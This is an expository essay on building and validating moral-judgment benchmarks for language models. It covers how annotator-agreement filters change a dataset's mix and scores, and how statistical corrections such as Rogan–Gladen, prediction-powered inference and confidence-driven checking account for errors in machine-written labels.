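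Annotators could choose any label instead of only accepting or rejecting the machine's, which in one respect made the check much better. The pipeline had intended one image in every pair to be neutral, but in 14.6% of the surviving pairs (about 480), annotators judged one image appropriate and the other inappropriate, overruling at least one intended label. Yerukola and colleagues could correct and keep these pairs, which a rule that dropped every rejected label would have discarded.

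### Two annotators and an expert

Hao and colleagues used a different rule for D2VBench. Two annotators marked each scenario "Qualified" or "Unqualified", depending on whether its value conflict was clear and close to daily life. Value experts decided only when the two disagreed. The same procedure applied to the answer options. The published account doesn't give a discard rate, so the 10,000 final scenarios could be nearly all of the candidates or a small fraction.

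Sending disagreements among annotators to an expert keeps items that a unanimity rule would discard. It also gives the expert the most influence over the cases where people differ, and the finished dataset doesn't show which cases those were. This seems acceptable for questions of quality, since somebody has to decide whether a scenario is too vague.

The choice of annotators can also produce consensus. Hao and colleagues required annotators to have a master's degree, score at least 85 out of 100 on a theory test, and reach a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.75 with expert labels on 50 samples. Trainees could repeat the practice rounds until they reached the required consistency. This is a good way to find people who will apply a definition as the experts intend. But for every dilemma, annotators also chose the option that best fits "universal values", which counts one and a half times as much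 as the others in a model's score. In one dilemma, a pesticide dealer faces a government ban on the family's main product, a father who calls any change a betrayal, and competitors who threaten a boycott. Annotators trained to agree with the same experts will probably disagree less on such a question than the public would.

### What a unanimity rule does to the mix

Suppose 60% of a team's scenarios are easy, meaning each person gives the more common answer 95% of the time. The other 40% are hard, and each person gives the more common answer only 65% of the time. Three people independently label every scenario "acceptable" or "wrong", and the team keeps only the scenarios they all agree on.

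All three can agree on the more common answer or on the less common one. The chance of unanimity is therefore

- 0.95³ + 0.05³ = 0.857 for an easy scenario
- 0.65³ + 0.35³ = 0.318 for a hard one

The team keeps 64% of its scenarios (0.6 × 0.857 + 0.4 × 0.318). Easy scenarios make up 51 of those 64 percentage points, so their share rises from 60% to 80%. The table compares this rule with others. Its last column shows how often two people who had no part in the filtering would agree with each other on the remaining scenarios.

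| Rule | Scenarios kept | Easy share | Agreement between two new people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 100% | 60% | 76% |
| Two of two agree | 76% | 71% | 80% |
| At least four of five agree | 78% | 75% | 82% |
| Three of three agree | 64% | 80% | 83% |
| Five of five agree | 51% | 91% | 87% |

If the team measures agreement among its own three checkers on the final dataset, it will get 100% whatever the scenarios are, because it deleted every item on which they disagreed. Agreement between two new people is a fairer measure, but the deletions have raised that too, from 76% to 83%, without improving any scenario or label.

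Filtering also raises model scores. A model that answers like an ordinary person would match the majority of the three checkers on 79% of scenarios before filtering and the published label on 88% afterward, as would a fourth person. Some of the remaining labels would still be doubtful, because one in five surviving scenarios is hard, and on about one in seven of those, all three checkers happened to give the less common answer.

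The filter also changes the mix of topics if people agree more about some than others. If half of a dataset's items were easy ones about care and half were hard ones about sanctity, the unanimity rule would leave a dataset that was 73% about care. Good performance on that dataset would then mostly show that models handle questions about care well.

*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) contains an example of inflated agreement. One of three annotators labelled only 184 of 1,677 items, and the other two agreed with each other more on those items than they did overall. Their macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the separate labels, was 0.490 on the 184 items and 0.379 overall. Nobody had set out to choose easy passages, but whatever led the third annotator to label an item also favoured passages on which the others agreed more.

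The same effect applies to *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, which compared people and models on items that had already passed the ETHICS filter. The high agreement it found was therefore on questions that an earlier group had found easy to agree on, and it may be a poor guide to how either people or models would do on contested ones.

### A hundred dilemmas and two questions

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, collected new human answers for 100 items adapted from *DailyDilemmas*, which was built without human labels for what to do. They tested whether models treat a person differently when the text states the person's race and gender than when the model must infer them from a logic puzzle. GPT-4 rewrote the dilemmas to remove demographic clues, people reviewed the rewrites, and the team dropped any dilemma it could not adapt without changing its meaning.

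Three annotators answered several questions about each dilemma. They chose an option after reading the story alone, then chose again after reading the bad consequence of each option. They also marked whether the story describes the person concerned in good, bad or neutral terms, and which option is better for that person, regardless of morality. The last column of the table follows from the published agreement rates, because with three annotators and two possible answers, the three pairwise agreement rates determine how many answers were unanimous.

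| Question | Agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa | Dilemmas with a unanimous answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What should one do? (story alone) | 65–68% | 0.32 | 49 |
| What should one do? (with consequences) | 66–69% | 0.36 | 52 |
| Which option is better for the person described? | 94–98% | 0.92 | 94 |

(The question about good, bad or neutral terms fell in between, with a kappa of 0.71.)

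The kappas and agreement rates on what to do imply chance agreement of about 50%, which means that the annotators chose the two options about equally often. Skewed labels therefore don't explain the low kappas. Knowing the consequences barely raised agreement, so the annotators were probably weighing the same facts differently. A unanimity rule would have discarded about half of these dilemmas, compared with 36% in the invented example, so the example had a larger share of easy scenarios than dilemmas of this kind do.

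Shafiei and colleagues used answers to the question about the person's benefit as their ground truth, citing the near-perfect agreement on it as support. This discarded no items, but it had a similar effect to filtering because it replaced a question on which people disagree with one on which they almost always agree. In one dilemma, a teacher sees a close friend, also a teacher, bullying students. Most annotators would report the friend, but the ground truth is "stay silent" because that is plainly better for the friend.

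Scoring decisions by whether they favour the person described is reasonable for the study's main comparison. To measure which way a model's decisions moved when they hid someone's race or gender, the researchers needed a fixed direction, whether or not it was the morally right one. The problem is that they report that hiding the labels increased "harmful decisions" by 4.4 percentage points, where harmful means going against the person described. A model that switched from staying silent to reporting the bully would add to that figure. The kappa of 0.92 shows that people agree about who gains, but it doesn't support the idea that favouring that person is morally safer.

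### The case for filtering

Some items should be discarded. If a norm concerns four fish and an image generator draws five, the question about the norm has no correct answer, and a model marked wrong on it has made no mistake. Defective items also shrink the measured differences between models. If a tenth of a benchmark consists of broken two-option items with effectively random labels, a perfect model scores 95%, and a real ten-point gap between two models shrinks to nine. Checking where human annotators disagree is an inexpensive way to find many of these items.

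Whether dropping contested items does harm depends on the dataset's purpose. ETHICS was meant to test whether models can predict widespread moral judgments, so it is right to leave out questions that have no widely shared answer. A benchmark of clear cases will detect serious failures, such as a model that can't tell that unprovoked cruelty is wrong. Dropping contested items becomes a problem when researchers treat a high score on such a benchmark as evidence of good moral judgment in general, or when dataset builders advertise a collection of dilemmas but remove the ones people disagreed about.

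Filtering also doesn't necessarily make a dataset easier. *PADMÉ* (2026) used models to filter machine-generated comparison pairs for testing automatic evaluators of AI agents. Three people judged 150 of the pairs and rated their confidence from 0 (a guess) to 2 (certain). Filtering raised agreement on the labels, but the raters' average confidence barely changed, from 1.49 before to 1.51 after. If the filter had mainly removed difficult pairs, confidence on the remaining ones should have risen. The sample is small, and confidence is only one sign of difficulty, but a builder could easily run the same check on a moral dataset.

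### Telling defects from disagreement

The simplest way to separate faulty scenarios from contested ones is to use separate questions. The invented team could first ask checkers whether a scenario makes sense and contains enough information to judge, and then whether the act is wrong. It would drop scenarios that fail the first question and keep those that split people on the second. Yerukola and colleagues asked separate questions but then applied all the conditions together. If they had published how many pairs failed each condition, readers could tell how much of the 61% was faulty material.

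Annotators may mark few items as unclear when given the option. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* describes a dataset whose annotators could mark an example as very unclear instead of labelling its emotion. They did so in 3,411 of 211,225 rows, or 1.6%. If that is typical, a filter that removes a third or more of a dataset is mostly removing intelligible text.

Annotators don't always agree about an item's quality. In *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (2026), nine annotators judged whether the items in an image-search benchmark were valid. They reached only moderate agreement, and agreed less on what was wrong with the invalid ones. Whether a moral scenario contains "enough information" is probably at least as debatable. Someone who thinks motives matter will want to know more about the nurse's lie than someone who thinks lying is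 always wrong.

Confidence ratings help to distinguish guessing from disagreement between people who are sure of their answers. Agreement was higher on the 41 *PADMÉ* pairs for which all three people said they were certain (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.545) than on the other 109 (0.270). But an alpha of 0.545 still leaves plenty of cases in which people were certain and disagreed. Guessing doesn't explain those cases, and a team that asked for confidence could find and keep them.

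The pattern of disagreement over time can also help show whether the texts or the annotators are the cause. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined labels for political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, annotators most often disagreed about whether a text was negative or neutral. The paper attributes this to the indirect way speakers express criticism, which is a property of the texts. In the later batches, agreement fell as confusion rose across all pairs of labels at once, which the paper traces to annotators labelling on autopilot and working at different times. A team can correct faults like these by relabelling the texts instead of discarding them.

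Some disagreements are about the categories themselves. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) compared an automatic tagger of logical words with human judgments and found 25 disagreements. In about 10 of them, semanticists also disagree about the correct category. The same may well be true of moral categories. People who disagree about whether a white lie expresses "benevolence" or "conformity" may understand the lie equally well but draw the boundary between the two values in different places.

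### Keeping every label

A team can also keep the items that annotators disagree on and publish each annotator's label. Requiring unanimity becomes impractical as the number of annotators grows. *STABLEVAL* (2026) analysed MT-Bench, a set of chatbot replies with about seven human ratings each. Ratings were unanimous for only 16.6% of the 960 replies, so a unanimity rule would have discarded five in six. Yet by the paper's estimate, only 8% were highly ambiguous. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in annotators' reliability, which can be estimated only if the dataset records who gave which label. When the researchers left out some of the annotators, rankings of the chatbots by majority vote changed more than rankings by methods that account for reliability.

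In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 Americans each rate 30 posts from X (formerly Twitter), for a total of 32,370 ratings of 5,211 posts. The raters scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each post expressed each of the 19 values in a refined version of Schwartz's theory. For the post "Not all disabilities are visible!", everyone saw concern for others and nobody saw tradition, but people differed widely on whether it expressed humility.

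The raters agreed very little, even after training on the values and a qualifying test. The table gives the average rank correlation between one person's ratings of a post and another set of ratings. The correlation is 1 if both put the 19 values in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| One person's ratings compared with | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, without extra training | 0.165 |
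| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on consensus labels | 0.294 |
| The same model, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

The figures exaggerate the disagreement, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. Most values score 0 for most posts, so if two people each see one faint value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is −0.05 even though they agree on the other 17 values. The calculation also leaves out posts in which neither person saw any values, although they agreed perfectly on those.

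Some of the disagreement was systematic. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly people held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post, a pattern that careless clicking wouldn't produce. To model these differences, the researchers asked each person 25 extra questions, chosen because an earlier group had disagreed about them most. A statistical model then combined the answers with GPT-4o's predictions to estimate how that person would rate a new post.

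Training on consensus labels raised the correlation from 0.165 to 0.294, and adjusting for individuals added another 0.040. For the training set, Epstein and colleagues took 1,000 posts with many ratings and kept the 600 on which raters agreed most. This use of filtering is much safer than the ones above because they tested the model on 1,496 other posts that they had not selected for agreement. Any harm the filter did to the model would have shown up in the results.

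The ratings also suggest that a consensus filter would remove posts about some values more than others. The typical gap between one rater and the rest was about 1.6 points for caring and for humility, but 0.4 for personal security. The gap is smaller for personal security partly because few posts concern it, and people easily agree that a value is absent. Still, a team that kept only posts with close agreement on every value would tend to lose those that might express care or humility, which are important topics in a moral dataset.

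Individual models suit a service that ranks posts by what each reader values, because it can use a separate prediction for each person. A benchmark that scores models against one answer per item can't use these predictions directly, though it could publish the share of people who chose each answer and give credit accordingly. Individual models also need many more labels than most spot checks provide; this study had about six per post.

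### Selecting for controversy

Some dataset builders instead keep the items that divide opinion. ETHICS came with a separate set of about 1,000 contentious items, on which people had split within ten points of 50–50. This let researchers study disagreement without making the main scores harder to interpret, but items with intermediate agreement, such as a Reddit post on which 75% of voters agreed, fell into neither set. Many everyday moral questions are probably in that range.

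Models offer a cheaper but less reliable way to find contentious items. The models that *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* tested in 2020 did poorly at telling contentious items from clear ones, with an AUROC of 56% to 69%. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random contentious item as more contentious than a random clear one, so guessing would score 50%. Current models are far more capable and may do better.

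Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, used disagreement among models to select dilemmas. They wanted to test whether a model can predict its own eventual decision on a dilemma, so they needed dilemmas without an obvious answer. They generated 750, had three models judge each one, and kept only dilemmas with a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.2. This measure is 0 when the judges give identical probabilities and rises as their probabilities move apart. The final benchmark has 196 dilemmas, about a quarter of those generated.

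This rule favours dilemmas on which the judges lean clearly in different directions, which isn't quite the same as selecting for difficulty. If all three judges gave each option a 50% chance, the divergence would be 0 and the dilemma would be discarded, even though every judge was uncertain. The rule may be good enough for a test of self-prediction, but for a dataset about human moral disagreement it would need a check against people, because models trained in similar ways can all be confident about questions that divide the public.

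The replicated political science tasks allow a rough estimate of how many divisive texts such a rule would discard. Models disagreed more often on the texts that had divided the students, but any two of them still gave the same label three times out of four. At that rate, three models would disagree on only about 38% of those texts, so a rule that kept only texts on which three models disagreed would discard most of the texts that divided people. The tasks used yes-or-no questions about political texts, and the rate for moral dilemmas could be higher or lower.

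Selecting for human disagreement can distort findings too. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* re-examined a pattern in language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In earlier work, certain logical words seemed to mark the sentences people disagreed about most, but that work had used only items on which five annotators split three to two. The pattern disappeared in items not selected for disagreement. A moral dataset that contains only contested dilemmas could mislead in the same way, for instance by making people look more divided over honesty than they are. Dataset builders can guard against this by publishing a random sample of items drawn before any filtering, with every annotator's labels.

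## What a checked sample allows one to say about the unchecked labels

Researchers can use a random sample with human labels to work out how mistakes among the unchecked labels affect their results, and sometimes to correct for them. The invented team can expect people to dispute about 900 of its 10,000 labels. This section counts a disputed label as a mistake until its last part, which covers scenarios with no single right label.

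### How mistaken labels change benchmark scores

Suppose the mistakes fall on a random 9% of the scenarios. A tested model gets a point when its answer matches the label, which happens when both are right or both are mistaken. With two possible labels, a model that is right 95% of the time scores

0.95 × 0.91 + 0.05 × 0.09 = 86.9%

and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 82.8%. Even a perfect model would score only 91%. The five-point gap between the first two shrinks to 4.1 points. In general, random mistakes multiply every gap by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the share of mistaken labels. The ranking survives, but the team needs about half as many scenarios again to detect the smaller gap.

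If a fraction *e* of the labels are wrong and the mistakes are spread evenly among the other *k* − 1 possible labels, the measured accuracy gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *ek*/(*k* − 1). In NormAd-ETI, which has three possible labels, a majority of workers disputed about 13% of the sampled labels. If they were right, a true ten-point gap would be measured as about eight points.

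All of this assumes that the tested models' mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's. Let *a* be a model's true accuracy and *s* the share of scenarios on which the model and the labeller are both mistaken. With two labels, the model's score is

*a* − *e* + 2*s*

Model A is right on 95% of scenarios and model B on 90%. By chance, A would repeat 45 of the labeller's 900 mistakes and B would repeat 90. If B repeats 300 instead, it scores 87.0% against the machine labels, slightly above A's 86.9%. A model that repeats all 900 and makes no other mistakes scores 100%, although it is right on only 91% of scenarios.

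Tested models are likely to share mistakes with the model that wrote the labels. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* found that commercial models' moral reasons resembled one another's more than they resembled people's, and *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) cites evidence that different language models often make highly correlated errors. Builders may also test the model that wrote the labels, or its successor. The overall agreement rate can't reveal these shared mistakes, but scoring the tested models against both the machine's labels and people's on the 300 checked scenarios can. A and B would each match about 261 of the machine's labels, but A would match people on about 285 scenarios and B on about 270.

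Skewed labels can distort a ranking even without shared mistakes. In the invented benchmark, a model that gave the human answer to every scenario would score 91%, while a program that always answered "acceptable" would score 93%, because the machine gave that label to 93% of the scenarios. An average error rate of 9% therefore isn't enough to tell whether a ranking is reliable.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models redo 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the machine labels and human ones. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from small models did so for half. Agreement among the human labellers on a task did not predict this risk, and a model's accuracy predicted it only weakly. Results close to the threshold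 of statistical significance were the most likely to be wrong.

### Correcting with the labeller's error rates

A team can use its human labels to correct a total or an average without assuming the machine's labels are true. It can't make this correction from the machine's output alone. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves this for models that compare pairs of texts, because the comparisons don't distinguish a text's quality from the model's bias toward, say, longer answers.

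The oldest method comes from medical testing, where Rogan and Gladen described it in 1978. Suppose the invented team wants to know what share of its scenarios people would call wrong. In the sample, the machine caught 9 of the 24 scenarios that people called wrong (a *sensitivity* of 37.5%) and passed 264 of the 276 that they called acceptable (a *specificity* of 95.7%). If people would call a share *θ* of all scenarios wrong, the machine should flag

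0.375*θ* + 0.043(1 − *θ*)

The machine flagged 7%, and solving for *θ* gives 8%. In general,

*θ* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to people's. Here it is 0.33, so dividing by it triples any error in the numerator. If the machine had raised 9 false alarms in the sample instead of 12, the estimate would have been 11%.

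The same formula can correct a tested model's accuracy for label errors if "flagged" now means that the model's answer matches the label. With random mistakes on 9% of labels, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.91, so *J* is 0.82, the factor by which the gap shrank. Model A's corrected accuracy is (0.869 + 0.91 − 1) / 0.82, or 95%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to models that grade other models, and adds a way to choose which items people should label to make the interval as narrow as possible. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the equation in reverse to adjust a pass mark. If a rule allowed at most 8% of scenarios to be wrong, this labeller would have to flag no more than 7%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the error rates in the estimation itself and can let them differ between parts of the data.

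All these methods assume that the error rates in the checked sample also hold for the unchecked items. The main advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it doesn't require the two groups to have the same mix of labels. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a test in which the share of correct items differed between the checked sample and the rest. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within about 0.7 points of the truth on average, while another method, with intervals nine times narrower, missed by up to 14 points.

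The assumption fails when the labeller's error rates differ between models. For model B, which repeats 300 of the labeller's mistakes, *J* is 0.63. A team that corrected B's score with A's error rates would estimate B's accuracy at 95%, the same as A's, when its true accuracy is 90%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case in biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. A third model graded their answers, with a *J* of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. The raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, and the 95% interval excluded zero. With another grader, the corrected gap was 22 points, also in the wrong direction. Separate error rates removed the bias against Gemma but gave an interval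 from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler advises researchers to report *J* for each tested model and to weaken their claims when it is low or differs between models.

### Correcting with the average difference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the machine's figure for the unchecked items and adds the average difference between human and machine labels in the sample, without estimating the labeller's error rates. In the invented benchmark, the machine labels 7% of scenarios "wrong", and in the sample people use that label one percentage point more often than the machine does, so the estimate is 8%.

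This correction works however bad the machine's labels are, provided that the checked items are a random sample of the same collection and the human labels are the ones the team wants. It fails if the check sways checkers toward the machine's labels. If seeing those labels had led checkers to accept half of the ones they would otherwise have disputed, the correction would halve and the estimate would be 7.5%.

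The method is unbiased but can be imprecise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for the method, for a version of it with a tuned weight, and for the Rogan–Gladen correction. It also proves that the plain method is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. The next table applies these formulas to the invented benchmark. Its last column shows how many human labels alone would give the same precision.

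| Method | Estimated share "wrong" | 95% margin | Equivalent human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 10,000 machine labels, uncorrected | 7% | ±0.5 points | (biased) |
| 300 human labels alone | 8% | ±3.1 | 300 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8% | ±8.3 | 41 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 8% | ±3.4 | 240 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned weight | 8% | ±2.9 | 341 |

The uncorrected machine labels have by far the smallest margin of error, but their interval excludes the 8% estimated from people's labels. Adding the 9,700 unchecked machine labels makes the plain prediction-powered estimate slightly less precise than the human labels alone. The estimate's correction depends on the number of scenarios where people and the machine disagreed (27), which varies more from sample to sample than the number that people called wrong (24).

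The tuned version, often called PPI++, starts from the human labels and lets the machine's labels adjust them only as much as they deserve:

human share in the sample + *λ* × (machine's share in the unchecked items − machine's share in the sample)

Setting the weight *λ* to 1 gives the plain method, and setting it to 0 ignores the machine's labels. The best weight for this benchmark is about 0.36, at which the machine's labels improve the estimate about as much as 40 extra human labels would. If the machine had flagged 8% of the unchecked scenarios and 7% of the sample, using this weight would raise the estimate from 8%, based on human labels alone, to 8.4%.

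The gain depends on the correlation between human and machine labels, which is 0.35 in the invented benchmark, about the same as kappa. If the two labels were equally common and agreement were still 91%, the correlation would be 0.82, and the 300 human labels combined with the machine labels would give about the same precision as 860 human labels alone.

Machine labels help more with comparisons between models. Scored on the 300 human labels alone, model A would lead model B by 5 points, with a margin of error of ±4.2. Adding the machine's labels for the other 9,700 scenarios would narrow the margin to ±2.5, as long as the labeller's mistakes are random. If B makes the same mistakes as the labeller, the estimate is still unbiased, but the margin narrows less.

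A fixed answer key has the practical advantage that one set of human-labelled scenarios serves every tested model, whereas in Fiedler's setting people had to mark each model's own answers. On the biology questions, the tuned method correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that missed the true lead of 4.8. It is the best of the methods Fiedler compared, but it can't fully correct for a labeller that inaccurate.

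Even a successful correction applies only to totals and averages. The team would know that people would call about 8% of the scenarios wrong, but not which ones. The correction leaves the individual labels unchanged, so it doesn't help anyone who uses them one at a time, for instance to train a model.

### Choosing which labels to check

The same correction can be written as a weighted count. Each scenario had a 3% chance of being checked, so each checked scenario stands for about 33. The machine labeled 700 scenarios as wrong. The sample contains 15 wrong scenarios that the machine missed, which add 15 × 33.3 = 500, and 12 false alarms, which remove 400. The estimated total is 800 wrong scenarios, or 8% of the dataset.

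Egami and colleagues' *design-based supervised learning* (2023) turns this into a corrected label for every text, which researchers can use in regressions as well as averages. The corrected label is the machine's label plus, for a checked text, the difference between the human and machine labels divided by the text's chance of being checked. A single corrected label can fall far outside the 0-to-1 scale (a missed "wrong" with a 3% chance of being checked becomes 33.3), but the corrected labels are right on average. The method assumes that researchers know each text's chance of being checked and that no chance is zero. They can therefore check hard cases more often if they set and record the chances in advance. Li, Kang and De Bie's 40 hard moral cases would have been more useful with these chances recorded.

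Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, deliberately gave texts unequal odds of being checked. In their method, *confidence-driven inference*, the model labels each text and estimates how likely the label is to be right. People check more of the low-confidence texts. As their labels come in, a second program learns how the model's confidence relates to its actual mistakes and adjusts the odds. The final estimate weights each checked text according to its odds and uses a tuned *λ*.

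Suppose the invented machine reports low confidence on 1,000 scenarios. The next table gives the margin on the share of "wrong" scenarios for three ways to allocate 300 checks, with *λ* fixed at 1. In the middle column, 600 of the 900 mistakes are among the low-confidence scenarios, and in the last column stated confidence is unrelated to mistakes.

| Scenarios checked | Confidence is informative | Confidence is worthless |
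| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 at random | ±3.4 points | ±3.4 points |
| 100 unsure, 200 confident | ±2.7 | ±3.8 |
| 200 unsure, 100 confident | ±3.4 | ±5.3 |

The last plan is too extreme even when the machine's confidence is lower where it makes more mistakes. Under this plan, each high-confidence scenario that people check stands for 90 others, so one unexpected mistake changes the estimated total by 90.

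Gligorić and colleagues tested their method on five quantities from published social science datasets, using GPT-4o's labels and 500 human labels for each. The table gives the gain in effective sample size, which is how many more human labels a human-only estimate would need for the same precision. The last column shows how often a 90% interval based only on GPT-4o's labels contained the value from the full set of human labels.

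| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, random checks and *λ* = 1 | GPT-4o alone: intervals that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of hedging on politeness | +30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and "us" on politeness | +319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between words such as "expert" and a headline's stance on global warming | +103% | +14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news texts | +30% | +21% | 2% |
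| Share of right-leaning news texts | +64% | +61% | 90% |

GPT-4o's labels agreed most with human labels on the global warming headlines (a kappa of 0.57), but using them alone gave a link in the wrong direction. The problem that made the plain estimate worse than human labels alone in the invented benchmark also causes the negative gains in the third column. None of the five quantities concerns moral verdicts. The method assumes that the texts represent the population of interest and that researchers can get a human label for any text they choose.

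Later work has mostly addressed the method's weaknesses. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, reused the GPT-4o labels but set each label's odds of being checked from the model's stated confidence, without the program that learns from its mistakes. This often gave wide intervals, because the model was overconfident. Their remedy mixes these odds with equal odds, giving more weight to equal odds when confidence is a poor guide. On three text datasets, the mixture was essentially never worse than either set of odds alone. Ordinary intervals are also invalid if a team keeps checking labels until the result looks clear. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* provides intervals that remain valid whenever checking stops.

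Baumann and colleagues found that two such corrections, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, reduced false positives to the expected rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With only 100 human labels and no machine labels, false positives were around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and machine labels without a correction. A corrected estimate often contains little more information than its human labels, so it will miss small effects that a large uncorrected set would seem to detect. For a team mainly concerned about false findings, analysing the human labels alone is a serious option and much simpler.

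### Repeating the finding with human labels

A small dataset allows a more direct test: replacing the machine's labels to see whether the result changes. Zhang and colleagues did this for Moral Composition Arena, their benchmark of 229 acts. Ten models repeatedly chose which of two people was morally better, and these choices determined each person's Elo rating, the system used in chess. Some of these people had done one act and others two. The main finding was that a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong rated 35.0 points above a person with two minor virtues, although the separate ratings of their acts added up to almost the same total. With a 35-point gap, the higher-rated person is chosen about 55% of the time.

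The finding depends on a language model's labels of which acts were extreme or minor. When three people relabelled every act blind, their median matched the language model's rating on 90.4% of acts. The tested models had never seen the labels, so Zhang and colleagues could regroup the results without running those models again.

| Labels used | Profiles with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong | Profiles with two minor virtues | Gap in rating |
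| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's | 20 | 10 | +35.0 |
| The human median | 13 | 19 | +36.9 |
| The model's, without the acts people rated differently | 13 | 10 | +40.6 |

The gap was positive for all ten tested models in every row. This result is better evidence for the finding than any agreement rate, because it takes into account whatever pattern the mistakes had.

The group sizes also show that a few mistakes can affect many profiles. The 160 two-act profiles reuse only 20 of the acts, and people rated two of those 20 differently from the model. Those two acts appear in 31 profiles (19%). The counts in the table fit only if people changed one act's rating from +2 to +1 and the other's from −1 to +1. Only one of the 229 ratings was off by more than one level, so it must have been for one of the 20 acts the finding relied on.

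The regrouping depends only on the ratings of those 20 acts, so relabelling them alone would have been enough to test this result. The invented team can't relabel 10,000 scenarios, but it could find the ones a particular finding depends on and have people label those.

A rerun supports only the finding it repeats. Zhang and colleagues also found that profiles with an act of loyalty were rated higher than their separate acts predicted, and profiles with an act of care were rated lower. That pattern depends on the benchmark's moral categories, which are separate from the model's ratings. The human majority agreed with these categories on 86.5% of acts and disagreed on the other 31, so the pattern needs its own rerun.

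### When there is no single right label

The corrections so far treat a human label as the right answer for each text, or at least as the target. That makes little sense for a dilemma on which people disagree. Alternatives are to estimate a separate figure for each group or to report a range.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) estimates how offensive or polite each age group finds a set of texts, and sends more of the human checking to groups whose ratings the model predicts badly. On offensiveness, 90% intervals from GPT-5.2's ratings alone contained the group's true average 12% of the time. Asking the model to answer as a member of the group raised this to 13%, and giving it a few human-labelled examples raised it to 53%. A prediction-powered correction, which uses human ratings to correct for the model's errors,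 raised it to 95%.

Directing checks to the hardest group, people aged 50 and over, reduced that group's average error on offensiveness only slightly, from 5.6 points with random checks to 5.2, while the average error across all age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0. Researchers could apply the correction in the same way to a moral dataset presented as representing several cultures, provided they have checkers from each culture.

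*Ambiguity-aware bounds*, from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, take the second route and require no single true label. Nakamura, Tan and Yean, the students who replicated the political science tasks, start by marking each text as clear or ambiguous. A text is ambiguous if the written rules leave more than one label defensible. They then calculate the result twice, once with every ambiguous text labelled 0 and once with every ambiguous text labelled 1. For an average over *N* texts, with *A* = 1 for an ambiguous text and *Y* for the label, the two ends are

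lower: (1/*N*) Σ (1 − *A*)*Y*

upper: the lower end + the share of ambiguous texts

Suppose 1,200 of the hypothetical team's scenarios are ambiguous, and the machine labeled 400 of those "wrong". The other 300 of its 700 "wrong" labels are then on clear scenarios. The share of wrong acts is between 3%, if none of the ambiguous acts are wrong, and 15%, if all of them are. The team has no grounds for a more exact figure.

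People can estimate how many of 10,000 scenarios are ambiguous without reading them all. Several models label every scenario, and the number on which they disagree serves as a first estimate. People then judge a random sample, and the errors they find, scaled up to the full dataset, correct that estimate. For example, if people check 300 scenarios, each one represents about 33. If the models disagree on 1,000 scenarios, and the sample includes 12 ambiguous scenarios that the models missed and 6 clear ones on which they disagreed, the corrected estimate is 1,000 + 400 − 200 = 1,200.

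The basic version assumes that the labels on clear texts are correct, though Nakamura and colleagues also describe an extension that relaxes this assumption. The assumption would be risky for the invented benchmark, because people rejected 12 of the 21 "wrong" labels they saw, and some of those scenarios may have been clear. Marking a clear text as ambiguous only widens the range, but missing an ambiguous one can make the range too narrow, so the students advise marking a text as ambiguous whenever another label can't be ruled out.

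On contested material, that advice can produce a range too wide to use. Shafiei and colleagues' three annotators disagreed about what to do in 51 of 100 dilemmas. If each disagreement marks an ambiguous dilemma, the bounds on any share calculated from those labels are 51 percentage points apart. The bounds on the gap between two models can be narrower, because an ambiguous dilemma can't affect the gap if both models give the same answer to it. A team could therefore score both models on the clear dilemmas and calculate bounds only over the ambiguous ones where the models' answers differ.
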